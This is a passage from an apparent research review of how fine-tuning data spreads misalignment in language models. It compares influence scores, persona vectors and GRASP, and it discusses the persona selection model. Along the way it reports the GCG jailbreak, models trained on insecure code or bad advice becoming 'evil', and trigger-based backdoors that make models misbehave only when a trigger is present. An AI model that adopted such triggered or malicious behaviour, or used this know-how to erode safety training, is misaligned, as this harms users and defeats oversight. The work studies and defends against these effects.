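The ranking failed without the safe answers. He et al. suspect that other factors affect similarity to the harmful answers alone. One possibility, under the first-order rule, is that a training step makes both a harmful answer and a refusal more likely. If the step raises the log-probability of the harmful answer by 0.5 and that of the refusal by 0.7, the model will refuse more often, even though the harmful answer also became more likely. Subtracting similarity to the safe answers turns the score into a forecast of the change in the log-odds of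 complying rather than refusing, apart from the effect of scaling the gradients.

Many of the selected examples were lists or calculations, which a check for harmful content would not have removed. When the researchers rewrote the answers in 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, compliance rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. They suggest that such data may teach the model to begin its answer with something like "1." instead of an apology. The score could also be used to find safer data for the same task. Compliance was 41.0% after training on 100 random school mathematics problems and 19.4% after training on the 100 lowest-scoring ones, with similar accuracy (21.0% and 19.2%).

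He and colleagues knew which behaviour they feared and collected examples of it, so their score ranks training data only by its predicted effect on that behaviour. It couldn't have revealed an effect they weren't looking for, such as a model mentioning goblins more often. Outcomes also varied between repeat runs, with a standard deviation of 17.4 percentage points for the highest-scoring Dolly examples.

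Later, *Follow the Gradient* applied the idea to a much larger dataset. It scored all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, by how similar their gradients were to those of unsafe answers from an existing collection. The gradients came from a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, that had not trained on Tulu 3, so this too was a forecast. The researchers removed the highest-scoring 20%, trained three other models on the rest, and attacked them with GCG, which adds an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request. Compared with training on all of Tulu 3, removing the examples lowered the attack's success rate from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen 3 1.7B, from 38% to 30% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 48% to 41% for Olmo 2 1B. When a language model instead chose the same amount of data to remove by checking each example for unsafe content, the rates were 47.3%, 39% and 46%.

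Removing more data helped only up to a point. For Llama 3.2 1B, the success rate was lowest, at 30.3%, with 20% of the data removed, and rose back to 39.0% with 40% removed. The filter compared each example only to unsafe answers, and at 20% removal it had discarded about 40% of two subsets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. One discarded WildJailbreak example was a plain refusal of a harmful request. Removing 40% may therefore have discarded data that was keeping the model safe.

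*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) constructs harmless requests that the model initially refuses, pairs them with ordinary helpful answers, and examines when training on these pairs also makes the model willing to answer harmful requests.

### Insecure code before and after training

Emergent misalignment is a harder test, because insecure code resembles praise for dictators much less than a helpful list resembles a helpful answer to a harmful request. *Follow the Gradient* took the insecure examples from the original research and an equal number of secure ones, and scored each example by how similar its gradient was, on average, to the gradients of harmful answers from models trained on the insecure code.

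The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. It is 0.5 for a score no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

| Model supplying gradients | Source of harmful answers | AUC after training on insecure code | AUC before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | Mistral | 0.865 | 0.431 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen | 0.832 | 0.502 |
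| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen | 0.604 | 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Mistral | 0.247 | 0.535 |

The headline figures of 0.865 and 0.604 measure how well the score explains misalignment after the fact, because the gradients and the answers both come from misaligned models. With gradients from the original models, the AUC was close to chance for Qwen and below chance for Mistral, so a developer would have learned almost nothing by using the score to choose between the two datasets. For smaller Qwen models before training, the AUC was at most 0.590.

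Even for explaining the harmful answers, a high AUC is weaker evidence than it appears. A model that has learned to write insecure code would have to undo some of that training to write secure code, so the gradients of secure examples may point away from the harmful answers. This would raise the AUC even if the insecure examples had no special similarity to those answers. The experiment also didn't include retraining with some code examples removed, so it doesn't show that the high-scoring examples caused more misalignment than the others.

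*Follow the Gradient* suggests that forecasting worked for Tulu 3 but not here because the connection between insecure code and general harm is more indirect. Another possible explanation is that the overlap grew during training, as it did in the toy model with an adjustable shared feature. Gradients taken at the end would then show an overlap that was barely present at the start.

### Which bad advice matters most

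In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) removed high-scoring examples and retrained the model to test whether those examples cause more misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong advice about careers, and did the same for cars and education. They asked the misaligned model 44 questions ten times each, and a judge rated how well each answer fitted human values. The target gradient weighted answers positively if they were worse than average for their question and negatively if they were better, which removed features common to all answers, such as being in English.

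Training on all the career advice produced misaligned answers about 45% of the time. The researchers then retrained without a fifth of the data, using twelve combinations of starting values and data order for each version. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth reduced the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The choice of examples made a much larger difference when they trained on just 5% of the data, with rates of up to 60% for one selection and only 20% for another.

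EK-FAC did slightly better than the cosine of the gradients, so the curvature term added little here. Both did better than WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text. When the researchers mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly (AUC 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC), but removing data chosen by EK-FAC changed misalignment slightly more than removing data chosen by WildGuard. Recognising bad examples is therefore a different task from finding the examples that cause the most spillover, which is another reason not to rely on AUC alone.

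An example's influence may partly reflect how well it teaches the task itself. Models trained on the least influential fifth of the examples gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset. Some of the reduction in spillover therefore came from weaker learning of the trained behaviour.

Paulo and colleagues looked for a property of influential examples that a human reader could recognise. In one of the most influential examples, the assistant tells a customer service worker to explain a career break by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. In one of the least influential, it recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years' experience who had asked for an advanced one. The researchers had a language model rate examples for wrongness, potential harm, vulnerability of the user, subtlety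 and confidence. Influential examples tended to be more wrong and more overconfident, but the correlations were only moderate, and choosing data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence. An example's length and training loss predicted little about its influence.

The most influential examples also differed between models. For the advice on cars, the rankings from most pairs of models had Spearman correlations between 0.3 and 0.6, and for careers and education some correlations were negative. Random variation can't explain most of this difference, because rankings from repeat runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. The differences between models may be why no simple description of the text accounted for the scores.

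All these influence scores explain spillover after the fact, because they use the misaligned model's gradients and answers, but they can still help forecast a later run. When the researchers used scores from Qwen or Llama models to choose which data to remove before training OLMo, the scores were usually informative, but less so than OLMo's own. A developer could therefore misalign a small model on purpose and use it to screen data for a larger one. This would be unreliable for finding the worst examples, because the scores vary between models.

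### Replacing answers with directions

A target answer contains much that is unrelated to the behaviour of interest. Kowal and colleagues give the example of a misaligned answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws. Standard influence functions traced this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

Their alternative, Concept Influence, keeps the influence formula but replaces its target, the log-probability of an answer, with ⟨*v*, *a*⟩. Here *a* is the model's activation at one layer and *v* is a direction that represents a trait such as "evil". For the answer about revenge, the method identified training examples about conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression.

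The researchers compared four methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using datasets of opinions, medical advice, code and mathematics in which half the answers were bad. They removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, retrained, and had a judge score the new models for evil and sycophancy. The two methods that need less computation measure how far a training answer's activations lie along *v*. Vector Filter uses this measurement directly, while Projection Difference subtracts the same measurement for the original model's own answer.

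| Method | Time for 1,000 examples | Needs the fine-tuned model? |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | Yes |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | Yes |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds | No |
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds | No |

The times for the first two methods exclude the time spent estimating *H*. Concept Influence gave the best results for the evil trait in Qwen on all four datasets. Training on the full insecure code dataset produced an evil score of only about 1 out of 100, while training on the most influential examples produced a score about ten times as high. But Projection Difference did best for sycophancy in Qwen on the opinions and medical advice datasets. Vector Filter sometimes completely failed to find the mathematical mistakes that made Qwen more evil.

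Both gradient methods explain spillover after the fact, because they use the fine-tuned model and its worst answers. The methods that need less compute can forecast spillover. Kowal and colleagues derive them from Concept Influence by replacing *H* with the identity matrix, then doing the same to a second matrix, which describes how a change in activations on the training input affects those on the test input. The second replacement assumes that the change carries over intact, but a forecast of spillover needs to establish how much of it carries over. This assumption may explain why these methods did worst when the training material was furthest from the test questions.

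The shortcut worked well on ordinary data. Training Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a collection of human-written conversations, raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. All these evil scores are low, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method would work on more dangerous data.

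### Interactions between examples

Per-example scores imply that the effect of a group of examples is the sum of their individual effects, which can be false even in simple cases. If a dataset contains the same harmful example twice and one copy is enough to teach the behaviour, removing only one copy changes nothing. Each copy should therefore score near zero, even though removing both would prevent the behaviour.

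The bad-advice datasets show redundancy of this kind. A random 5% of the career examples caused about as much misalignment as all of them, whereas they would have caused a twentieth as much if every example had an equal effect and the effects added up. Kowal and colleagues also combine scores for groups of related examples, but adding scores doesn't reveal how the examples affect one another. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect interactions either.

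Training examples can interact strongly. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples and added different numbers of refusals. The rate of harmful answers was 91.8% with no refusals, 72.1% with ten, 26.4% with fifty and 23.0% with a hundred. The effect of each refusal depended on how many others were in the dataset, even on the log-odds scale, where the toy model's effects add up. The first ten refusals lowered the log-odds of a harmful answer by about 0.15 each, and the last fifty by less than 0.004 each.

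Examples can also combine to teach a distinction. Qi and colleagues added three made-up words to each of the 100 harmful requests and mixed in 100 refusals of harmful requests without those words. The trained model gave harmful answers to 63.3% of harmful test requests with the three words, but to only 4.2% of those without them. The refusals taught the model when not to apply what it had learned from the harmful examples, so the effect of each set depended on the other.

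Researchers can measure interactions between training examples directly through datamodelling, which involves retraining on many subsets of the data and fitting a second model to the outcomes. But a dataset of 6,000 examples contains about 18 million pairs, and every subset requires another training run.

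## Similarity inside the model between training and test material

A researcher can record a text's activations by running it through the original model once, which takes far less computation than retraining on many subsets of the data. If trained behaviour spreads to contexts that the model already represents similarly to the training context, researchers could use these recordings to predict where it will spread.

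Researchers have compared training and test material in three ways. Some compare the wording, style or subject of the texts without looking inside the model. Others compare the model's activations on training and test prompts, which could show where a behaviour will spread. A third group measures how far the activations on training answers lie along a direction that represents a trait such as "evil", and this could show which behaviour will spread.

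### Similar texts

Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B separately on datasets for mathematics, code, sentiment, toxicity and relations between sentences, then tested each version on all these tasks. Similarity of style or meaning did not consistently predict which datasets would help with school mathematics problems. The MNLI dataset was very similar to the mathematics data on both measures, but training on it lowered accuracy slightly, from 9.8% to 9.3%. Training on customer reviews from the retailer Flipkart, which had a very different style, raised accuracy to 14.6%.

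A shared subject was no more reliable as a predictor of transfer. Training on Amazon reviews lowered accuracy on Flipkart review sentiment from 63.6% to 40.0%, while training on toxicity data raised it to 83.9%. Training on code helped with school mathematics more than training on arithmetic did (19.2% compared with 13.4%), but training on mathematics slightly reduced accuracy on code.

Krishna and colleagues attribute much of this to less obvious properties of the data. The code answers were closer in length to the mathematics test answers than the arithmetic answers were. Label balance also mattered, as the trained model's accuracy on film reviews fell from 77.2% to 57.8% when the share of negative Flipkart reviews was raised from about 20% to 50%. These results concern abilities rather than traits, and the original model had no assistant training, so part of each gain may come from learning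 to answer in the expected form. They still suggest that a developer comparing two datasets should check answer length and label balance as well as subject.

### How a change could travel between similar activations

The first-order rule gives a reason to look inside the model. Consider a single layer that multiplies its incoming activations *a* by a table of weights *W*. Let *e* be the direction in which the layer's output should move to make the training answer likelier. One gradient step changes the weights by *η* × *e* × *a*ᵀ, a table whose entries are the products of the entries of *e* and *a*. If another prompt produces the activations *a*′, the layer's output for that prompt changes by

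*η* × ⟨*a*, *a*′⟩ × *e*

The answer determines the direction of the change, *e*, and the similarity of the activations determines its size. Suppose the training prompt has activations (1, 2) and *η* is 0.1. The layer's output then moves by 0.5*e* for that prompt, by 0.4*e* for a prompt with activations (2, 1), and not at all for one with activations (2, −1).

This calculation covers one layer, one token and one step, so it can't replace the full gradient. But it shows that a measure based only on prompts leaves out *e*, and one based only on answers leaves out ⟨*a*, *a*′⟩.

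### Distance from the training prompts

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether models become more misaligned on prompts that lie closer to the training data. They averaged the original model's activations over the training prompts, taking each activation at the prompt's last token, and measured

distance = 1 − cosine similarity between a test prompt's activation and this average

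Researchers fine-tuned six models on insecure code or bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, in twelve combinations. The test prompts were 822 real user requests to which a small model with an evil system prompt had given evil answers. A judge scored each fine-tuned model's answers for evilness from 0 to 100.

The trained models gave more evil answers to prompts closer to the training data in all twelve cases, with an average Spearman correlation of −0.73. The correlation was only −0.07 for the original models, so the pattern arose through training.

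The correlation of −0.73 is between averages for groups of prompts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and divided them into groups of up to 20. Averaging within groups removes much of the variation between individual prompts. If the relationship is linear and the remaining variation is independent, a correlation of about −0.23 between individual prompts could produce −0.73 between groups of 20. Distance may therefore predict fairly well which kinds of prompt are at risk, but poorly whether any one prompt is.

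The researchers also report the correlation at the layer where it was strongest, which a forecaster wouldn't know in advance, although many other layers showed the same pattern. The result also depends on how distance is measured. For Gemma-3-27B trained on insecure code, Euclidean distance reversed the sign of the correlation because it mostly reflected the length of the activation vectors. Those vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosines between 0.95 and 0.99. In the single-layer calculation, two prompts at opposite ends of that range, with activations of the same length, would change by amounts that differ by only about 4%. Such similar directions would be one reason for a change to spread almost everywhere.

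Distance failed to predict changes in evilness when the meaning of the prompt stayed the same. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight standard questions, which changed average evilness by 52 to 74 points on four models. In the three cases where they tested whether distance predicted these changes, the correlations were between −0.06 and −0.12. For paraphrases, the correlations ranged from −0.23 to +0.07.

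A direction fitted to the fine-tuned models' evilness scores did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 for added tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. It can't forecast the effects of a training run, because fitting it requires the fine-tuned model's answers. A developer could use it after a first round of testing to choose which untested prompts to examine next.

### Overlap between sets of prompts

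An average discards the ways in which the training prompts differ from each other. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, kept this information by finding the main directions in which the activations of the training prompts vary. They then calculated how much of a test prompt's activation lies within the space spanned by those directions:

overlap = length of the part inside the space / total length

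Both lengths are measured after subtracting the training average. Suppose the training prompts vary along only the first two of three dimensions, and a test prompt differs from their average by (3, 0, 4). The part of this difference within those two dimensions is (3, 0, 0), so the overlap is 3 / 5 = 0.6. The calculation resembles tangent-space overlap, but it uses activations rather than parameters.

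Zhang and colleagues expected prompts with high overlap to change in the same way as the training prompts. They fine-tuned two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters on insecure code or risky financial advice and recorded how each prompt's activations shifted. They then checked how well the main directions of the training prompts' shifts could reproduce each test prompt's shift.

At the middle layer, overlap at the last token accounted for about 84% of the variation in how well this worked, averaged over three combinations of model, training data and test questions, compared with about 3% for overlap with random directions. The relationship was much weaker at the final layer (26%) and when the researchers averaged over all the tokens in a prompt (18% to 25%). The result fits the single-layer calculation, in which similar inputs lead to similar changes. The experiment links overlap to the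 direction of an internal shift, but it doesn't establish that prompts with more overlap produce more harmful answers.

The size of the change also depends on how much the model learns. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. Lower training loss was associated with lower alignment on 320 questions about harmful topics, with a correlation of 0.84. Similarity measured in the original model is the same however long training lasts, so a developer can't predict the size of the change from similarity alone.

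### Fragile questions

Models may answer some questions badly after almost any harmful fine-tuning. A predictor could then succeed by identifying these questions, without using any information about the particular training data.

The same objection could also be raised against another of Zhang and colleagues' results. They recorded the original model's activations for each test question and measured how far these lay along 150 random directions. They then used a regression on the 150 measurements to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be. The cross-validated *R*², which is the share of variation the predictions account for on held-out questions, ranged from 0.22 to 0.52 across the settings. In one case, the typical error was 19.7 points, compared with 26.5 for always guessing the average.

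The regression learns from the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so a developer can't use it to make predictions before that model exists. It uses nothing from the fine-tuning data. Its predictions show that the original model's activations contain information about which questions will go wrong, but this would be true even if the same questions went wrong after every kind of training.

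A question's fragility is probably part of the explanation but not all of it. In most of the models that Zhang and colleagues trained, scores on the two larger question sets correlated with those of the pretrained model, which had never had assistant training. The average correlation was 0.30, so the pretrained scores accounted for about 9% of the variation. Some questions also held up better than others across several fine-tuned models, although the pattern changed with the training data.

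Li and colleagues' distance uses the training data, so this objection applies to it less directly. But the questions closest to the training data may still happen to be the fragile ones. For their three advice datasets, prompts closer to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which left more room for an evil answer. They did not find this for insecure code. A stricter test would also measure each prompt's distance from a dataset the model was not trained on. If that distance predicted how evil the answers were equally well, closeness to the training data would explain little.

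### The complaint against persona explanations

Li and colleagues object to explanations in which a model acquires an evil persona, which they think treat the model too much like a person and leave the mechanism unclear. They argue that a general persona should appear regardless of how close a prompt is to the training data. They compared models trained on insecure code with original models made evil by an instruction or by eight examples of evil answers in the prompt. The table gives the correlation between evilness and distance from the insecure-code data on 2,000 unfiltered user prompts.

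| Model | After training | Evil system prompt | Eight evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

The average correlation for the evil system prompt is −0.08, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that fine-tuning does something different from prompting. The models differ widely, though. In Olmo, distance predicted evilness as well under the system prompt as after training, even though the prompted model had never trained on insecure code. For that model, closeness to the code data may mark the prompts that are easiest to answer in an evil way. The Qwen3.5 and Gemma results support the claim that training produced a different pattern from prompting.

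The experiment is evidence against a persona that is equally strong in every context, but it doesn't rule out one whose strength depends on the context, such as the Hitler persona that a model took on only when a particular format appeared.

### What the answers add

Wang and colleagues showed that training on right and wrong answers to the same questions has very different effects, even though comparing the prompts would give the same forecast for both. Zhang and colleagues paired chemistry questions from a public forum with either the highest-rated or the lowest-rated human answer. Both versions caused some broad misalignment, but the low-rated answers caused more.

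In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the topics fixed and varied the character in the answers. They generated answers to questions about health, careers and cars using a system prompt that specified an evil character. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, training on these answers caused much more misalignment than training on ordinary wrong advice, which had almost no effect under their strict definition of misalignment. A measure that detected the character in the answers would have distinguished the two datasets before training.

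Chen, Arditi and colleagues offered such a measure in *Persona Vectors* (2025). As Li and colleagues describe it, the method compares a model's activations under system prompts that ask for opposite traits, such as evil and kindness. The difference between the averages gives a direction:

*v* = (average with the trait − average without it) / length of the difference

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses a similar construction. To choose the layer, it adds candidate directions to the activations and checks which ones change the model's output most while keeping it coherent. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that such directions form early in pretraining and still steer the same trait in the finished assistant, so they are available well before fine-tuning.

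To forecast a dataset's effect, Chen and colleagues have the original model answer every training prompt itself, then compare its answers with the ones in the dataset:

projection difference = average of [⟨*v*, *a*(training answer)⟩ − ⟨*v*, *a*(own answer)⟩]

Here *a* is the average activation over the tokens of an answer. Subtracting the projection of the model's own answers matters because some subjects raise the projection on a trait direction whatever the answer is. Suppose training answers about crime novels have a projection of 2.1 on the evil direction and the model's own answers have 2.0. For gardening, the figures are 0.9 and 0.1. The crime dataset has the higher raw projection, but its projection difference is only 0.1, compared with 0.8 for the gardening dataset, so training on the gardening answers would require a larger change towards evil.

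Chen and colleagues reported that datasets with larger projection differences shifted the corresponding trait more. Kowal and colleagues' retraining experiments give more mixed support. Projection difference was the best of their four methods for sycophancy on two datasets, but not for evil.

The directions may not all represent their traits equally well, which could explain some of this unevenness, so a developer should check that a direction tracks the relevant behaviour before using it in a forecast.

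Even a good direction doesn't show where the trait will appear. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 evil answers to prompts that contained a trigger and 500 harmless answers to the same prompts without it. The models expressed the trait strongly when the trigger was present and hardly at all otherwise. If the evil answers had a projection difference of 2 and the harmless ones a difference of 0, the dataset's average would be 1. A dataset of mildly evil answers without any trigger could have the same average but make the model express the trait in ordinary conversations.

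### Overlap with directions that affect safety

A fine-tune can also weaken safety training without adding an evil trait. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, therefore look for the directions in parameter space that matter most for safe answers. Their theory assumes that the original model already gives the ideal safe answers, so a small parameter change *Δ* reduces the average log-probability of those answers by about

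damage ≈ ½ × *Δ*ᵀ*FΔ*

where *F*, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sharply the answer probabilities respond to movement in each direction. Suppose *F* assigns 10 to one parameter and 0.1 to another, with no interaction between them. Moving the first by 0.1 does as much damage as moving the second by 1.

Springer and colleagues estimated *F* from 100 safe answers and fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets. They calculated their overlap score, *Δ*ᵀ*FΔ*, on a compressed version of the weight changes. When they trained all parameters, the score mostly separated the harmless datasets from the risky and openly harmful ones. It did not separate the Alpaca examples selected by He and colleagues' gradient method from the harmless datasets, even though training Llama on those examples raised its average harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a scale from 1 to 5. With LoRA, the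 score had no clear relationship with harmfulness.

The researchers present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment. Because they calculate it from the finished model's weight changes, a developer can use it before testing the model for harmful answers, but not before training.

Their theory also suggests why an early forecast could be too optimistic. If *g* is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and *H* is its table of second derivatives, the parameters move after a short training time *t* by approximately

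−*tg* + ½*t*²*Hg*

The first term may have no component along the safety-sensitive directions. The second term, which describes how the path bends, can still move the parameters along them. In that case, movement along those directions grows with *t*² and the damage with *t*⁴, so doubling a short training run would multiply the damage by 16. The experiments tested the shape of *F* and the overlap score, but not the fourth-power law. Springer and colleagues say that calculating the second term for real models currently takes too much computation.

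*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi et al., 2026) looks for a similar overlap among activations. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. If the directions for "careless advice" and "harm" had a cosine of 0.3, moving the activations one unit along the first would also move them 0.3 units along the second. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the paper compares training examples, including their answers, with a harmful direction and finds a shared geometry that pushes the model's output towards harm.

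### Removing a direction during training

A direction can correlate with misalignment without helping to cause it. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, allows a more direct test. A researcher chooses a direction *v* for an unwanted concept and removes it from the activations *h* throughout training:

*h* without the concept = *h* − ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ × *v*

The model then has to learn the task without using that direction. If it still learns the task but the unwanted behaviour no longer spreads, the behaviour probably spread partly through that direction. If the spread stops but the model also fails to learn the task, the result is ambiguous, because weaker fine-tuning should cause less spread anyway.

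Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, report that removing a concept from the activations reduces unwanted effects. They add that this can harm performance, because the model may need the concept for legitimate parts of the task. Their alternative, GRASP, lets the model keep using a concept as it already does but prevents training from strengthening that use.

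GRASP begins with an ordinary LoRA fine-tune. At each layer, it finds the strongest single pattern in the weight change, which consists of a direction *v* that the layer reads and a direction *u* that it writes. It then discards the fine-tuned model and trains again from the start, removing this pattern from every gradient *g*:

new *g* = *g* − ⟨*g*, *uv*ᵀ⟩ × *uv*ᵀ

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that an unwanted persona pushes the weights in the same way in every example, while a complex task pushes them in many different ways. With enough examples, the match between the strongest pattern and the persona is then at least

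1 − 2*m* / √*r*

where *m* is the strength of the task's average gradient relative to the persona's, and *r* is the number of roughly equal patterns that make up the task. A match of 1 is perfect. If the task's gradient is a fifth as strong as the persona's and consists of 16 patterns, the match is at least 0.9. If the task's gradient is twice as strong, the bound is 0 and guarantees nothing.

GRASP removed all measured misalignment from a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on insecure code, while keeping 98% of the fine-tune's task performance. In a much smaller model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, it cut misalignment to about a fifth. It also more than halved the rightward political drift caused by training on financial advice from Reddit. These results are good evidence that part of the spillover passes through a small set of directions that aren't necessary for the task.

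Directions found in one fine-tuned model may not apply to another. Li and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from Olmo-3.1-32B trained on bad medical advice, and removing it reduced that model's misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. When they instead removed a direction extracted from a copy of Olmo trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3%. A developer who blocked the direction from an earlier incident could make a new model worse. The two kinds of training produced almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of −0.04. The format of the data may account for some of the difference, since rewriting datasets as code without changing their content reduced misalignment by about half on average.

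### Traits that nobody thought to measure

A trait direction, like He and colleagues' gradient score, can be used to predict changes only in a behaviour that someone has chosen to measure. Suppose the average difference between the training answers and the model's own answers is (0.1, 3.0), and the evil direction is (1, 0). The projection difference is 0.1, which looks safe, although the training answers differ greatly from the model's own along the second dimension.

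Measuring more traits helps, and each new direction requires only a pair of opposing instructions and some sample answers. But before emergent misalignment from insecure code was known, this wouldn't have helped predict it unless someone had thought to test a coding dataset for evil. The size of the whole difference, here about 3.0, could show that a dataset is unusual, but a large difference may also come from a harmless change such as shorter answers or a new language.

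GRASP needs no list of traits, which is its main advantage over concept ablation fine-tuning. However, it can find a direction only after a complete fine-tune, so it can't help developers decide whether to run that fine-tune. If the researchers' assumptions fail, the strongest pattern it finds may represent the task itself. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that developers inspect the pattern and judge whether to remove it, which again depends on someone recognising what it represents.

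## Which explanation of the training data the model adopts

A model fine-tuned on insecure code could fit its training data by writing insecure code and changing nothing else, or by acting maliciously in general. All 6,000 examples in the original dataset were about programming, so none shows how the assistant should treat someone who asks about their marriage. Both explanations therefore fit the data equally well. Similarly, training data containing outdated bird names fits both an assistant that prefers old names and one that speaks as if it were in the nineteenth century.

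An explanation here is a general pattern of behaviour that would produce the training answers. It doesn't have to be in words, and may exist only as a setting of the model's parameters.

Researchers have proposed two accounts of why a model adopts one explanation of its training data over another. According to the persona account, the examples act as evidence about the assistant's character, and the character the model adopts depends on which ones were plausible before training. According to the ease-of-learning account, gradient descent finds the solution that requires the least change to the model. Domingues and colleagues call the matter contested, and point out that researchers can't test the existing accounts against each other while those accounts rest on different training set-ups.

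### Examples as evidence about a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out the persona account, which they credit to several earlier writers. *The persona selection model* has four premises:

1. To predict text well, a language model has to learn how many kinds of people and fictional characters behave. Pretraining therefore gives it a distribution over personas, which includes many possible versions of the assistant, such as helpful, rude and manipulative ones.
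2. Fine-tuning updates this distribution. If the assistant gives answer *y* to request *x* in a training example, personas that would have given *y* gain weight and the others lose it.
3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the prompt both affect which persona appears in a given conversation.
4. The persona largely determines how the assistant behaves.

A developer would predict how training affects behaviour in other contexts by asking what sort of character would give the training answers, and would expect the assistant to become more like that character in every context. A person who secretly adds vulnerabilities to someone else's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic, so training on insecure code should strengthen those traits.

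Marks and colleagues accept that fine-tuning can teach new abilities. They don't assume that the assistant has one consistent character, and they leave open how much of its behaviour comes from personas.

The persona account also covers training text that describes the assistant without showing its answers. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model was trained on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although no training example had shown it doing so. This fits the account because a statement about the assistant is evidence about its character. The account could also explain why Vetter and colleagues found that web documents about villains did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, since those documents are not evidence about the assistant.

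### Ten insecure answers

Bayes' rule makes the role of prior plausibility exact. The weight of each explanation after training is its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the training answers, and dividing by the total turns these weights into probabilities. Suppose that a model starts with three explanations of who the assistant is:

| Explanation | Prior probability | Chance of an insecure answer to a coding request |
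|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.989 | 0.05 |
| Malicious in general | 0.010 | 0.5 |
| Malicious only in code | 0.001 | 0.5 |

After ten insecure answers, the weight of the aligned explanation is 0.989 × 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. The weight of general malice is 0.010 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁵, and that of malice only in code is a tenth of this. The probabilities change as follows:

| Insecure answers | Aligned | Malicious in general | Malicious only in code |
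|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 47.3% | 47.9% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 8.2% | 83.4% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 90.9% | 9.1% |

The probability of general malice ends at about 91% because general malice and malice only in code give every training answer the same probability. The prior ratio of ten to one in favour of general malice is therefore unchanged after ten answers, and would be unchanged after 6,000. If the priors had been reversed, the same data would have produced a model that was malicious only in code.

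Examples from other contexts can distinguish general malice from malice only in code. Suppose that an assistant with general malice gives good answers to half of all questions outside programming, while an aligned assistant and one that is malicious only in code each do so 95% of the time. Each good answer on another subject then multiplies the odds of malice only in code, relative to general malice, by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. Four such answers would raise the probability of malice only in code from 9% to 57%, and ten would raise it to 98%. They would not make the aligned assistant more likely relative to the code-only explanation, because both assistants give good answers at the same rate outside programming. On this account, mixing ordinary conversations into a bad dataset confines the bad behaviour to its original context but does not remove it.

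The same reasoning fits the experiment in which a model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. The training data were inconsistent with an assistant that is always malicious, but they were consistent with one that the trigger makes malicious about everything and with one that it makes malicious only about code. The trained model also misbehaved on other subjects when the trigger appeared.

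### A feature for morally questionable characters

If fine-tuning selects among personas the model learned in pretraining, the selection should be visible in the model's activations. In June 2025, OpenAI looked for it in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large collection. Researchers can often tell what a feature represents from the texts in which it is most active. The team trained the autoencoder on activations from the base version of GPT-4o because they expected the relevant features to have formed during pretraining.

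OpenAI then measured how active each feature was on its misalignment test prompts before and after fine-tuning. One feature's activity rose notably more after training on incorrect answers than on correct ones. In the pretraining text, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, including a Nazi war criminal and a fictional villain. In the version of GPT-4o fine-tuned for ChatGPT, it was most active on jailbreaks that ask the model to take on an abnormal persona. OpenAI named it the "misaligned persona" feature.

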